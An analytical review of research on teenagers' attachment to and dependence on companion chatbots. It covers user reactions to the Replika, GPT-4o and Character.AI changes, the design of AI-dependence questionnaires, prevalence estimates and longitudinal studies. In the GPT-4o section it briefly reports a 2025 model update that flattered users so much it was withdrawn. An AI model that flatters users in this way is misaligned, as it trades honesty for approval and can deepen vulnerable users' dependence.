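Restoring a chatbot should relieve users whether their distress comes from attachment, grief or withdrawal, so their relief reveals little about the cause. Testing whether a different character also helps is more informative, but imperfect, because smokers can be loyal to a brand and widowed people sometimes fall in love again. It therefore matters how soon the substitute works and how well.

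Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion. For 19 of these, they could analyse Reddit posts and comments, about seven million in total, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Software marked each post or comment for signs such as anxiety, loneliness and suicidal feelings. They used posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to filter out unrelated trends.

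After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings by about 11%, though the second estimate is less certain. Do and colleagues also separated changes that removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, such as access to a character, from changes that only made the service worse or less convenient. In terms of odds, the rise in suicidal expression was about 46% greater after the first kind of change, and the rise in loneliness was about 35% greater.

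Anger at a worse product therefore doesn't fully explain the results. But a shutdown takes away both the activity and the character, so these results can't separate withdrawal from grief. Several of the increases faded within the two weeks, which fits either explanation but could also have happened because the most distressed users left the forum. The sample also favored changes that upset users, because most had to have provoked complaints to get onto the list.

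When the relationship itself was interrupted, the grief-related language in the posts became more positive in tone. Do and colleagues don't explain this odd result, but it may point towards grief, since people often use affectionate words when they write farewells to someone they loved.

### Replika's change of personality in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for all users without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

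De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the negative share rose from about a quarter to 38%. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, and those containing terms from a dictionary of mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Two of the researchers read 100 posts their software had classed as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it to the loss of the user's Replika.

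Grief and consumer anger were clearly present. Withdrawal may have been too, because the company had removed an activity that many users found rewarding. The posts don't show how much of the distress would have gone away if these users had found another bot for erotic role-play.

The researchers' experiments are more useful for this. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined that their app had been updated. About half read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and the rest read that it hadn't changed. Among those with a cold companion, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 if they could not return to the old version and 39 if they could. All three explanations predict the lower score.

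In another experiment, 302 users imagined different updates to their companion. One group read that it now understood language much better. A second group read that it could now talk to thousands more people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically better, and neither update reduced how much they could chat. Yet mourning scores averaged 40 in the second group, compared with 21 in the first and 14 among people who read that nothing had changed.

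Withdrawal doesn't predict this result, because the users hadn't lost any chatting time. Anger at a worse product doesn't predict it well either. Some of the reaction may have been jealousy, but that also suggests a bond, because people are jealous over someone in particular. The main weakness of this evidence is that everyone was reacting to an imagined update, and a score of 40 doesn't indicate intense mourning.

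De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. The users expected to be as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika (75 out of 100 in both cases), but they expected to mourn the Replika more, so they apparently distinguish grief from disappointment. Expected mourning averaged 64 for the Replika, 55 for a favourite game character and 75 for a pet. But these users were enthusiasts with an average age of 51, whom the researchers recruited through Replika's forums with the help of its chief executive, so a fifteen-year-old with a dozen Character.AI bots may react quite differently.

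### GPT-4o and the substitute that came with it

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 6 and 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. This was close to an ideal test of withdrawal, because users could keep chatting in the same app with the newer model OpenAI had substituted. If they had mainly missed the activity of chatting, most of them should have adjusted quickly.

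Many protested instead, under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 of their posts on X, from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, with 6% doing both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another compared using the new model to meeting a new person. People who post under the hashtag are the least satisfied users, so these percentages can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users, but the new model didn't work as a substitute for some of the protesters.

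Someone who favours the addiction account could reply that GPT-5 was a weaker dose. GPT-4o was known for its warmth, and Do and colleagues mention an April 2025 update that made it so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Perhaps users craved that style and would have accepted any bot that supplied it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested users' claim that the later models were less empathic and found that they were not. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because a model can be as empathic as before and still flatter its users less. A better test would be to offer these users an unfamiliar chatbot that flatters them as much as GPT-4o did.

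Anger was also a large part of the reaction, and it varied separately from grief. Lai found that posts about losing a choice used the language of rights almost twice as often as other posts (28% against 15%), but were not clearly more likely to mention friendship or betrayal. In a larger collection, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 8,548 posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o and nearly as many about OpenAI's response and whether to trust it. In comments reported in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version struggled with reasoning both wanted the old model back.

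Some users thought their companion had survived the loss of the model and was the same character on a new service. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe users who saved chat logs and personality descriptions and used them to recreate a companion elsewhere. One had partially "reincarnated" a companion on Gemini. Researchers who count how many teenagers switch apps therefore also need to ask whether they took the character with them.

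OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In early 2026 it announced that developers' access would end that February, and the protests continued.

### Character.AI's teenagers

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors is the most relevant interruption here, but there is much less research on it. The company announced the change on 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited minors to two hours a day and planned to end open-ended chat for them by 25 November (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

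Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that the company tried to soften the loss by consulting teenagers through a nonprofit, apologizing, giving users time to download their chat histories, and working with two organizations that help people at risk find support. Clinicians still worried that a sudden cut-off could be stressful for dependent users.

In WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*, a 13-year-old says, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots", and another teenager reports crying for days. Regret over lost memories fits grief better than withdrawal, because someone who only craves chatting can start again with a blank conversation. A third teenager, who had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available, lost a safe haven, which another source of comfort might partly replace.

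In their larger follow-up study, Namvarpour and colleagues found that some young users accepted the need for limits but objected to losing emotional and creative uses along with sexual ones. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, which are sensible requests whether they were experiencing grief or withdrawal.

Researchers don't yet seem to have followed a group of these teenagers to see what they did next. Some may never have left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age is easy and mentions anecdotal reports that young people still get in. But going back under a false birthday wouldn't show whether a teenager was grieving, craving or merely annoyed, since any of these would be a reason to do it.

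It would be more useful to know whether teenagers who moved to another app were content with a new character within a few weeks. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected before the cut-off, one teenager had tried similar apps and still missed the bot they had cared about most. That is what we would expect if the teenager was grieving, but it is only one post.

Character.AI offered a substitute called Stories, in which users choose between set options as the plot unfolds. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes it as restrictive and compares it to the "Choose Your Own Adventure" books. If teenagers don't take to Stories, we won't learn much from that either, because choosing from three options at a time is a poor replacement for both a lost friend and an evening of free role-play.

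### Grief that becomes compulsive

Someone can also grieve for a character and use chatbots compulsively. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied about 800 Reddit posts by users of all ages about the end of relationships with companions. People who thought they could reverse the loss often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into a chatbot to bring a companion back, knowing that she would "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop". The user would accept no other character, which is a sign of grief, but also couldn't stop doing something that hurt every time.

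Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain such cycles as ambiguous loss, the psychologist Pauline Boss's term for a loss that nobody can confirm, as when a relative goes missing. A companion that still answers to its name but talks like a stranger is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. Other people may also mock the user for mourning a chatbot, which makes the loss harder to get over. On this account, the repeated attempts should end once the user accepts that the companion isn't coming back. If the attempts continue after that, impaired control is the better explanation.

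People who chose to leave their companions seemed to find it easier to move on, perhaps because they controlled the ending or because they were already less dependent. One of them had followed strict rules against returning to the chat, sending "one last message" or replacing the character. The last rule may reflect a fear that a new character would restart the habit. If so, the problem was at least partly the activity itself, as we would expect in withdrawal.

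### Can love itself be an addiction?

A bond with one character would not rule out addiction if people can be addicted to a person. Philosophers and clinicians have debated whether such "love addiction" exists, and neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 recognizes it as a disorder.

In 2017 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues distinguished two views of love addiction. On the narrow view, only the most extreme and harmful forms of love can be addictions. On the broad view, even ordinary attachment lies on a spectrum with addiction, because similar brain chemistry underlies both. A happily married couple would then be mildly addicted to each other. Earp and colleagues argued that on either view, decisions about treatment should depend on harm and well-being, not on whether the condition meets a definition of disease.

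If every close bond is an addiction to some degree, as the broad view holds, Ana's parents learn only that she is fond of someone when they are told she is addicted. The similarity in the brain is also what we would expect if drugs act on systems that evolved partly to keep parents, children and partners together. Drug craving would then resemble love because it involves the same systems, and that resemblance wouldn't make love a disorder.

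The narrow view is harder to dismiss, because some people repeatedly leave a destructive partner, sincerely mean to stay away, and go back, which looks like impaired control. Critics object that the same pattern can have other causes, such as fear, lack of money, depression or an anxious attachment style, and that calling it addiction may hide them. They also worry about who would apply the label. Psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder well into the twentieth century, and a parent today might be quick to see illness in a teenager's romance with a person or a chatbot if the parent finds it embarrassing.

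A teenager's bond with a chatbot can be serious enough to need help without being an addiction, since psychiatry already recognizes some problems with attachment as separate disorders. DSM-5 includes separation anxiety disorder, an excessive fear of being apart from attachment figures that lasts at least four weeks in a child or teenager and causes significant distress or impairment. ICD-11 includes prolonged grief disorder, but only after the death of a person, so the loss of a chatbot doesn't qualify.

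Earp and colleagues are right that harm is the best reason to offer treatment, but harm alone doesn't show which problem a teenager has. A girl who stops eating after her chatbot disappears and a boy who can't stay off the app during exams are both suffering harm, but only the boy has clearly lost control of his use.

### Which cases fit which explanation

Attachment explains Ana's case better than addiction does, because she longs for one character and hasn't lost control of anything. If the company deleted the character, she would need time and some sympathy. Judging by their brief quotations, the teenagers who mourned their lost memories on Character.AI probably resemble her.

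Dan, who keeps reinstalling the app to chat in the middle of the night, fits the addiction account better. Another chatbot would probably keep him up just as late. Some real users resemble him. In Shen and colleagues' Reddit study, relapse was about as common among role-players as among people attached to a companion. Attachment wouldn't explain Dan's problem, but it's still unclear whether the problem deserves a diagnosis.

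Both explanations fit some of the most distressed users. One teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' first study missed the bot and felt anxious whenever offline, but felt bad while chatting because the bots were fake. The user who kept reviving a dead companion fits both more clearly. Neither explanation fits teenagers who are only annoyed by a new filter.

Beth, who also has a chatbot boyfriend but keeps deleting and reinstalling the app, is harder to classify. She has clearly lost control of her use, but the criteria she meets don't show whether she goes back for that particular chatbot or for chatting in general. Her parents could ask her whether she would still reinstall the app if that chatbot were no longer on it.

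## Questionnaires, prevalence and the direction of cause

Beth's parents can ask her whether she would miss one chatbot or chatting in general, and ask follow-up questions if her answer sounds odd. Researchers who want to know how many teenagers are like her have to ask thousands of them to rate the same few statements, then add up the ratings. Most figures for "AI dependence" come from such questionnaires.

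### How researchers build a scale

In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) followed the usual procedure to develop a scale of addiction to generative AI for Turkish undergraduates. They first defined the addiction, guided by Griffiths's components model, and divided it into salience, excessive dependency, mood modification and functional impairment. They then wrote 36 statements, drawing on existing scales for addiction to the internet, smartphones and games.

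Eight experts reviewed the statements, and the researchers cut 12 that were unclear or repeated others. They kept "Life would feel unbearable without GAI tools in my daily routine" at this stage but cut a similar statement about being unable to imagine such a life. A first group of 429 students rated the remaining 24 from 1 to 5. They also rated "Three plus five is eight", which was included to identify students who weren't reading the statements. After a factor analysis the researchers dropped six more statements, and answers from another 490 students confirmed that the last 18 fell into the four planned groups.

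Each of these steps is sensible, but no clinician examined anyone. The researchers defined the addiction at the start, and the later steps tested how well the statements fit together as a description of it. When they gave the finished scale to 803 more students, daily users of AI scored higher on all four parts, but they would probably also have scored higher on a scale that measured enthusiasm.

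### Two scales for school pupils

The largest test of such a scale on children took place in March 2025 in 72 schools in Wenzhou, a city in eastern China. In *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 19,484 pupils, aged about 12 on average, who had used generative AI at least once. The researchers reworded a ten-statement smartphone addiction scale to fit AI tools, and pupils rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Two statements were later dropped. The table paraphrases the remaining eight and adds a plainer description of each, which does not come from the study.

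| Statement | What it most directly describes |
|---|---|
| I have tried to spend less time on AI tools and couldn't | Impaired control |
| Long use has given me sore eyes or aching muscles | Physical strain |
| I use AI before bed, and I sleep less or worse for it | Harm to sleep |
| AI has hurt my schoolwork | Harm at school |
| I would be distressed if someone suddenly restricted my use | Possible withdrawal |
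| I feel uncomfortable if I go without AI for a while | Possible withdrawal |
| I have noticed my time on AI increasing | Growing use |
| I spend much more time on AI each week than three months ago | Growing use |

The statements about control, sleep and schoolwork are close to what ICD-11 requires for gaming. The two about growing use are much weaker signs of addiction, because DeepSeek's free chatbot had become hugely popular in China that January, and many pupils must have been using AI more in March than in December. Wang and colleagues also say that increased use is not necessarily a problem. No statement mentions a character, companionship or comfort, so the scale measures trouble with AI in general, including homework helpers.

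Scores run from 8 to 32, and the researchers tentatively propose 20.5 as the threshold for high scorers. A pupil could score 21 by strongly agreeing with the last four statements, giving a 2 to one of the others and strongly disagreeing with the rest. She would have reported no failure to cut down and no harm to her sleep or schoolwork. Dan, who keeps deleting the app and is failing two subjects, might give a 4 to each of the statements on control, sleep and schoolwork, a 2 to each of the two on withdrawal, and a 1 to the other three. He would score 19, below the threshold. Wang and colleagues say clearly that nobody should use the threshold for diagnosis, and these examples suggest they are right.

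Yang and colleagues adapted a scale of dependence on human partners to measure emotional dependence on AI. They replaced the partner with AI and reworded statements that still sounded romantic. Five experts then rated the new wording for relevance and clarity, and a group of adolescents tried it and commented on it. Wang and colleagues had done neither a formal expert rating nor a pilot test.

The trial with adolescents makes it more likely that pupils understood the statements. But removing the romance is a drawback, because a teenager with a chatbot boyfriend may feel exactly what the original statements described. Ana would probably score high on the adapted scale, while Dan, who hardly thinks about his chatbot during the day, would probably score low. Dan might well score higher than Ana on the Wenzhou scale. News reports could describe either as dependent on AI.

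### One label for three problems

Scales for students and adults vary even more. Vasiliu describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has 11 statements on preoccupation, loss of control and impairment and was tested by its developers on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight statements about trusting a chatbot too much, consulting it compulsively and struggling to manage without it. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, translated it into Spanish and gave it to 200 students in Paraguay. The scale in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* covers feeling insecure without AI and needing its reassurance, but also replacement anxiety and competitive pressure. A student afraid of falling behind classmates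 who use AI could score high on competitive pressure without being fond of any chatbot or having tried to stop using one.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviews 37 studies and sorts them by which of three different problems they examine: compulsive use, emotional dependence, or cognitive reliance, in which people hand over thinking they could do themselves.

Researchers often use the same word for all three. One paper in the review states that AI dependency is now recognized as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year says that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A third, presented as a study of reliance, is about emotional bonding, and another on "problematic use" is about plagiarism and cheating. Because the terms were unreliable, the reviewers compared results by what each questionnaire measured rather than by its name.

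A boy who can no longer write an essay without ChatGPT has a real problem, but he needs practice at writing, and a clinic for compulsive use would have little to offer him. In the review, this kind of cognitive reliance was associated with academic stress, trust in AI and weaker skills when the AI was unavailable. Some newer work explicitly defines AI dependence this way. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, for instance, defines it as excessive reliance on AI for cognitive tasks, so its findings shouldn't be quoted as evidence about companion chatbots.

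Teenagers are also scarce in this literature. More than half of the 37 studies used college or university students, and 17 came from China.

The mixture of meanings may be one reason studies disagree about mental health. Scores on the Wenzhou scale correlated with anxiety at 0.39. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a study of medical students, found a correlation of 0.34, and Yang and colleagues' emotional scale gave 0.17. Barrios and colleagues found a small difference between students with and without anxiety, which was no longer significant after they adjusted for background and studies. These four results are not replications of a single finding, though the samples also differ, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the questions.

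### Why consistent answers don't establish a disorder

Papers on new scales usually report Cronbach's alpha, a number that rises towards 1 as people answer the statements more alike. If all the statements vary to a similar degree, alpha is approximately

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. In Wenzhou, *k* was 8 and *r* was about 0.67, which gives 5.36 / 5.69, or 0.94. Most researchers would call that excellent.

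Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of statements, not whether they are ill. Eight statements about loving football would also produce a high alpha if fans agreed with all of them and everyone else with none. Including statements that repeat each other raises alpha too. The two Wenzhou statements about distress and discomfort without AI had a correlation of 0.80, so pupils treated them as nearly the same. And 38% of the pupils gave the lowest rating to all eight statements, perhaps because some of them had barely used AI. Their answers are perfectly consistent but show little about how compulsive users differ from keen ones.

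Factor analysis is a somewhat harder test, because it checks whether a single underlying quantity could explain why the answers vary together. The Wenzhou scale did well on some measures of fit and badly on one. Its RMSEA, an index of error, was 0.142, above the limit of 0.08 that the researchers had set. Even a perfect fit would not show what that quantity was. It could be loss of control, general unhappiness, how much a child uses AI, or a habit of agreeing with statements, since agreeing with any of the eight raises the score.

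The scale's correlations with depression, anxiety, insomnia and short-video addiction all lay between 0.37 and 0.41. A measure of compulsive AI use might show that pattern, but so might a measure of general distress. Satchell and colleagues' mock scale of addiction to friends also passed most of the usual tests.

Choosting statements by how well they perform statistically can make a scale less valid. Wang and colleagues dropped two statements, one about continuing to use AI despite trouble with other people and one about using it for longer than intended. The first is close to ICD-11's requirement of continued use despite negative consequences. Both were dropped because they fell below a statistical cutoff of 0.40, one of them by 0.004. A method better suited to four-point ratings gave both statements higher values, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of method affected which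 statements they kept. They kept the two statements about growing use because pupils' answers to those fitted their answers to the rest.

### From a score to a prevalence figure

To say how many teenagers are dependent, researchers have to choose a cut-off. Both Vasiliu and the Wenzhou team cite an estimate from *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, with an average age of 13, twice within a year. The pupils rated five statements, such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", on a scale from 1 to 4. Anyone whose average was above 2 counted as dependent. By that rule, 17.14% were dependent in the first wave and 24.19% in the second.

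The cut-off is very low. A pupil who answers four statements with a 2, which is on the disagreeing side of the scale, and the fifth with a 3 averages 2.2 and counts as dependent. In the first wave, 9.35% of pupils said that AI was damaging their studies or relationships, so at least 45% of the "dependent" pupils did not report this harm. The rise between the waves is also less dramatic than it looks. The average total went from 7.6 to 8.5 on a scale from 5 to 20, which was enough to move many pupils over such a low cut-off.

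Wang and colleagues reached a lower figure by using software to sort pupils into three groups with similar answers. Of the pupils who had used AI, 7.2% landed in the highest-scoring group. Nearly half of those surveyed had never used it, so the figure for all pupils would be about 3.6%. Being in that group doesn't show that a pupil is addicted, just as being in the tallest group of children doesn't show that a child has a growth disorder. The threshold of 20.5 picked out the high group almost perfectly, but the researchers point out that this is only because the group and the score came from the same eight answers.

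At the other extreme, Vasiliu cites a survey in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns of AI use in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates. About twice as many, 65.8%, said they had tried and failed to reduce their use. The surveys differ in their questions, cut-offs, ages and countries, so their percentages can't be compared to show a trend.

Even a well-made scale would mislead researchers who read its results as prevalence. Suppose that 2% of teenagers have a disorder of compulsive chatbot use, and that a scale identifies 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). In a school of 1,000 teenagers, 20 would have the disorder, and 18 of them would screen positive. So would 98 of the 980 who don't have it. In total, 116 teenagers (11.6%) would screen positive, but only 18 of those 116 (15.5%) would have the disorder.

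| True prevalence | True cases who screen positive, per 1,000 | Others who screen positive, per 1,000 | Total who screen positive | Share of positives who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14.0% | 32.1% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 18.0% | 50.0% |

With this scale, a tenth of a school would screen positive even if the disorder didn't exist. If the specificity were 83%, 17% would screen positive, about the same share as in Huang and colleagues' first wave. Some of the pupils in that wave may have had a problem, but we can't estimate how many without clinical interviews to compare their answers with.

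Other screening tests have gone through such comparisons. The two-question depression test used by Barrios and colleagues has a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of 92%. Depression is also common, which makes a positive result more likely to be correct. If 15% of a group were depressed, about 65% of those who screened positive would be true cases. If 2% were depressed, about 17% would be.

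An imperfect scale can still be useful as a first step. The school in the example could use it to choose 116 teenagers to interview instead of interviewing all 1,000, and would miss only two who needed help. But it would be a mistake to tell the parents of all 116 that their child has an addiction.

### Which came first in the Chinese study

A survey taken at one point in time can show that distressed teenagers use chatbots more, but not why. In a Jed Foundation survey, students who used AI when in distress reported more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson of the foundation told NPR it was unclear whether the AI contributed or whether students already in trouble were more likely to turn to it.

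Asking the same people again helps, and Huang and colleagues did so. They used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones:

- later dependence = *a* × earlier dependence + *b* × earlier depression
- later depression = *c* × earlier depression + *d* × earlier dependence

Each equation also has an error term and adjusts for age, gender and how well off pupils thought their family was. The "crossed" paths, *b* and *d*, measure how well each problem predicts the other later. If *b* is above zero, among pupils who were equally dependent at the start, the more depressed ones tended to become more dependent later. If *d* is above zero, dependence predicted later depression in the same way.

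Only the path from distress to dependence was statistically significant. Its coefficient, *b*, was 0.104 for depression and, in a separate model, 0.078 for anxiety. The path from dependence to distress was 0.018 in both models. Judging by the reported significance level, its true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.045, which the researchers would still call small.

The path that held, from depression to later dependence, is also modest. If two pupils were equally dependent in the first wave but one was a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more depressed, the model predicts that the more depressed pupil's later dependence score will be less than half a point higher on the scale from 5 to 20.

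Pupils who used AI to escape from problems or to avoid being alone also tended to score higher on dependence later. Those who used it for fun or information didn't, which is reassuring about the many teenagers who chat for amusement. But escape and social motives explained only a tiny part of the link between distress and later dependence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. That may have been reasonable for the AI they studied, but it is weak evidence about today's companion chatbots. They date their surveys to the spring and autumn terms of 2022, yet they report that the questionnaire gave pupils ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot as examples of AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and ERNIE Bot in 2023, so either the dates or the description of the questionnaire must be partly wrong. If the dates are right, most of the pupils were probably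 thinking of voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai, which few people use compulsively.

### What a cross-lagged model can and cannot show

A cross-lagged model avoids one simple mistake by comparing pupils with similar starting levels of dependence. Otherwise, if depressed pupils were already more dependent in the first wave and nothing changed afterwards, a correlation in the second wave could look like an effect of depression.

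Finding that depression came before dependence doesn't rule out a common cause. Suppose a girl's parents begin to separate in the spring. She becomes depressed at once, and by autumn she spends her evenings with a chatbot because the house is tense. Her depression came first, so her case adds to *b*, but the separation may have caused both the depression and the dependence. Researchers can adjust only for causes they have measured.

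Two pupils with the same score on a five-statement scale may not be equally dependent. If the more depressed one was more dependent from the start, the later difference in their dependence will look like an effect of her depression. Surveys months apart could also miss an effect that appears overnight and fades within a week, such as low mood after a sleepless night of chatting.

With only two survey waves, researchers also can't separate lasting differences between pupils from changes within one pupil. Gloomy children may be drawn to AI, or any child may turn to it when gloomier than usual. Parents mostly want to know about changes in their own child. With three or more waves, researchers can estimate each pupil's usual levels of gloom and AI use, then check whether heavier use tends to follow a gloomier month than usual.

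Research on earlier technologies gives some reason to doubt that the effect runs only one way. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts Huang and colleagues' result with research on internet addiction, where mental health and use affected each other. Studies that measured people several times have also found effects in both directions between smartphone addiction and depression.

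### A year with a chatbot

Longer studies of chatbot companionship have mostly followed adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science, covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

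Both results could be correct. Someone might feel more isolated after an evening with a chatbot without having lost any friends, and a broad, stable measure may change too slowly to show an effect within a year. Answers to a single question are also more affected by passing moods and chance. The two measures support different sides, so quoting only one would misrepresent the study. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

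In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, the platform most relevant here, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intense use, companionship and confiding in a chatbot at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. The evidence is therefore weaker than suggested by the paper's subtitle, which says that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being".

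The researchers report an indirect link. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the difference in well-being. But the researchers measured later use, time with people and well-being at the same follow-up. Someone who lost a job during the year, saw fewer people, felt worse and chatted more would fit the pattern as well as someone who saw friends less because of the chatbot.

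Another concern is the 63% who didn't answer the second survey, since people whose use had got out of control, or who had forgotten the app, may have been less likely to respond. Among those who did answer, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. More intense use at the start predicted who would still be using it, while using it mainly for companionship made no difference. This fits poorly with the idea that emotional bonds keep people on the app, though continuing to use an app for a year isn't a sign of compulsion.

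The evidence on teenagers is even thinner. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, calls studies that follow adolescents over time "especially limited" and discusses Huang and colleagues' study as an example. A study of American middle schoolers by Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and her team may soon help. In October 2026, when the study was still awaiting publication, Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggested effects in both directions. She said that young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse.

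### Four accounts of the same correlation

The link between distress and heavy chatbot use could arise in four ways:

- Use causes distress, for example by costing a teenager sleep or friends.
- Distress causes use, because a chatbot is an easy source of comfort or distraction.
- Each makes the other worse.
- Something else, such as trouble at home, causes both.

The best evidence on teenagers supports the view that distress causes use, but that evidence may be mostly about voice assistants. For companion chatbots, it seems more plausible that distress and use each increase the other, though so far this is only a reasonable guess. It fits the research on smartphones, and a lonely teenager who chats until four in the morning is likely to be less pleasant to be around the next day, which could deepen the loneliness.

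The possibility that anxiety and dependence on AI share a cause deserves more attention than it usually gets. Yang and colleagues found that pupils who reported more emotional abuse and neglect by their families were more anxious and more emotionally dependent on AI. The correlation between anxiety and dependence was 0.17, and it fell to 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for emotional abuse, exercise and family background. They interpret anxiety as a small part of how abuse leads to dependence. But the same numbers would appear if abuse made some children anxious and separately led them to look for a kinder listener. In that case, treating the anxiety might do little to reduce the dependence, and taking away the chatbot might remove a comfort while the abuse continued.

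None of these accounts settles whether the behaviour is an addiction. Huang and colleagues based their prediction that distress leads to dependence partly on self-medication theory, the idea that people with depression or anxiety use drugs for relief and then become addicted. Addiction researchers would therefore expect distress to come first, and so would critics who regard heavy chatbot use as a symptom of depression. A better test is whether heavy use continues after the distress lifts, but none of these surveys followed teenagers through treatment for depression.

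Experiments can deal with common causes better than surveys, because researchers can assign chatbot use at random. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is good evidence against the idea that companions hook almost anyone who tries them, but much weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If 2% of people are prone to compulsive use, a group of about 90 would include only about two of them.

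## What logged use shows

Questionnaires rely on teenagers to remember how much they chatted and to be willing to admit it. Telemetry, the records of use that a device, app or platform makes automatically, avoids both problems. It can show that a boy was typing to a chatbot at two in the morning even if he has forgotten, but not whether he wanted to stop.

### How well people know their own use

People are poor judges of how much they use their devices. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's reports of their phone, social media and other digital media use with logs of that use. Across 66 comparisons, reported and logged use correlated at only 0.38, so people's reports accounted for about 14% of the differences in their logged use. In another 49 comparisons, a group's average estimate came within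 5% of the logged average only three times. It was too high in 23 cases and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct the reports by subtracting a standard amount.

Random errors in self-reported use would mostly hide real correlations. But Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of the error depended on people's well-being. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their chatting more than happy ones do, a survey will link unhappiness to heavy chatting even when the logs show that both groups chat equally.

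Questionnaires about problematic use matched the logs even less well, with a correlation of 0.25. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a good measure of compulsive use should give Dan, at one hour a night, a higher score than Carla, at four hours a day. But the weak correlation means a high score is poor evidence of heavy use.

Only two of the 66 comparisons involved adolescents, and the review is older than today's companion chatbots. Some logs also count an app running in the background as use, and people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Parry and colleagues still consider logs the better measure of time spent, which seems right.

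### Two minutes a day

The first large set of logs on young people's AI use comes from Aura, which sells a parental monitoring app. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) analysed Aura's records for 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third of them (2,072) had used an AI app, including half of those aged 15 to 17. These users spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on AI apps and a median of 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds.

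These averages leave out the two-thirds of children who never used an AI app, and including them would lower the mean to about 45 seconds. The averages also evidently count days without any use, since 11 seconds is too short for a conversation. The children had about 141 days of records each, so a typical user spent roughly 25 minutes in total on AI apps over that period.

Most of these minutes were spent typing. Aura identifies AI apps mainly through its own on-screen keyboard, and adds network data for ChatGPT. Time spent reading a chatbot's long reply may therefore not count, and anything a child says aloud or types in a web browser does not.

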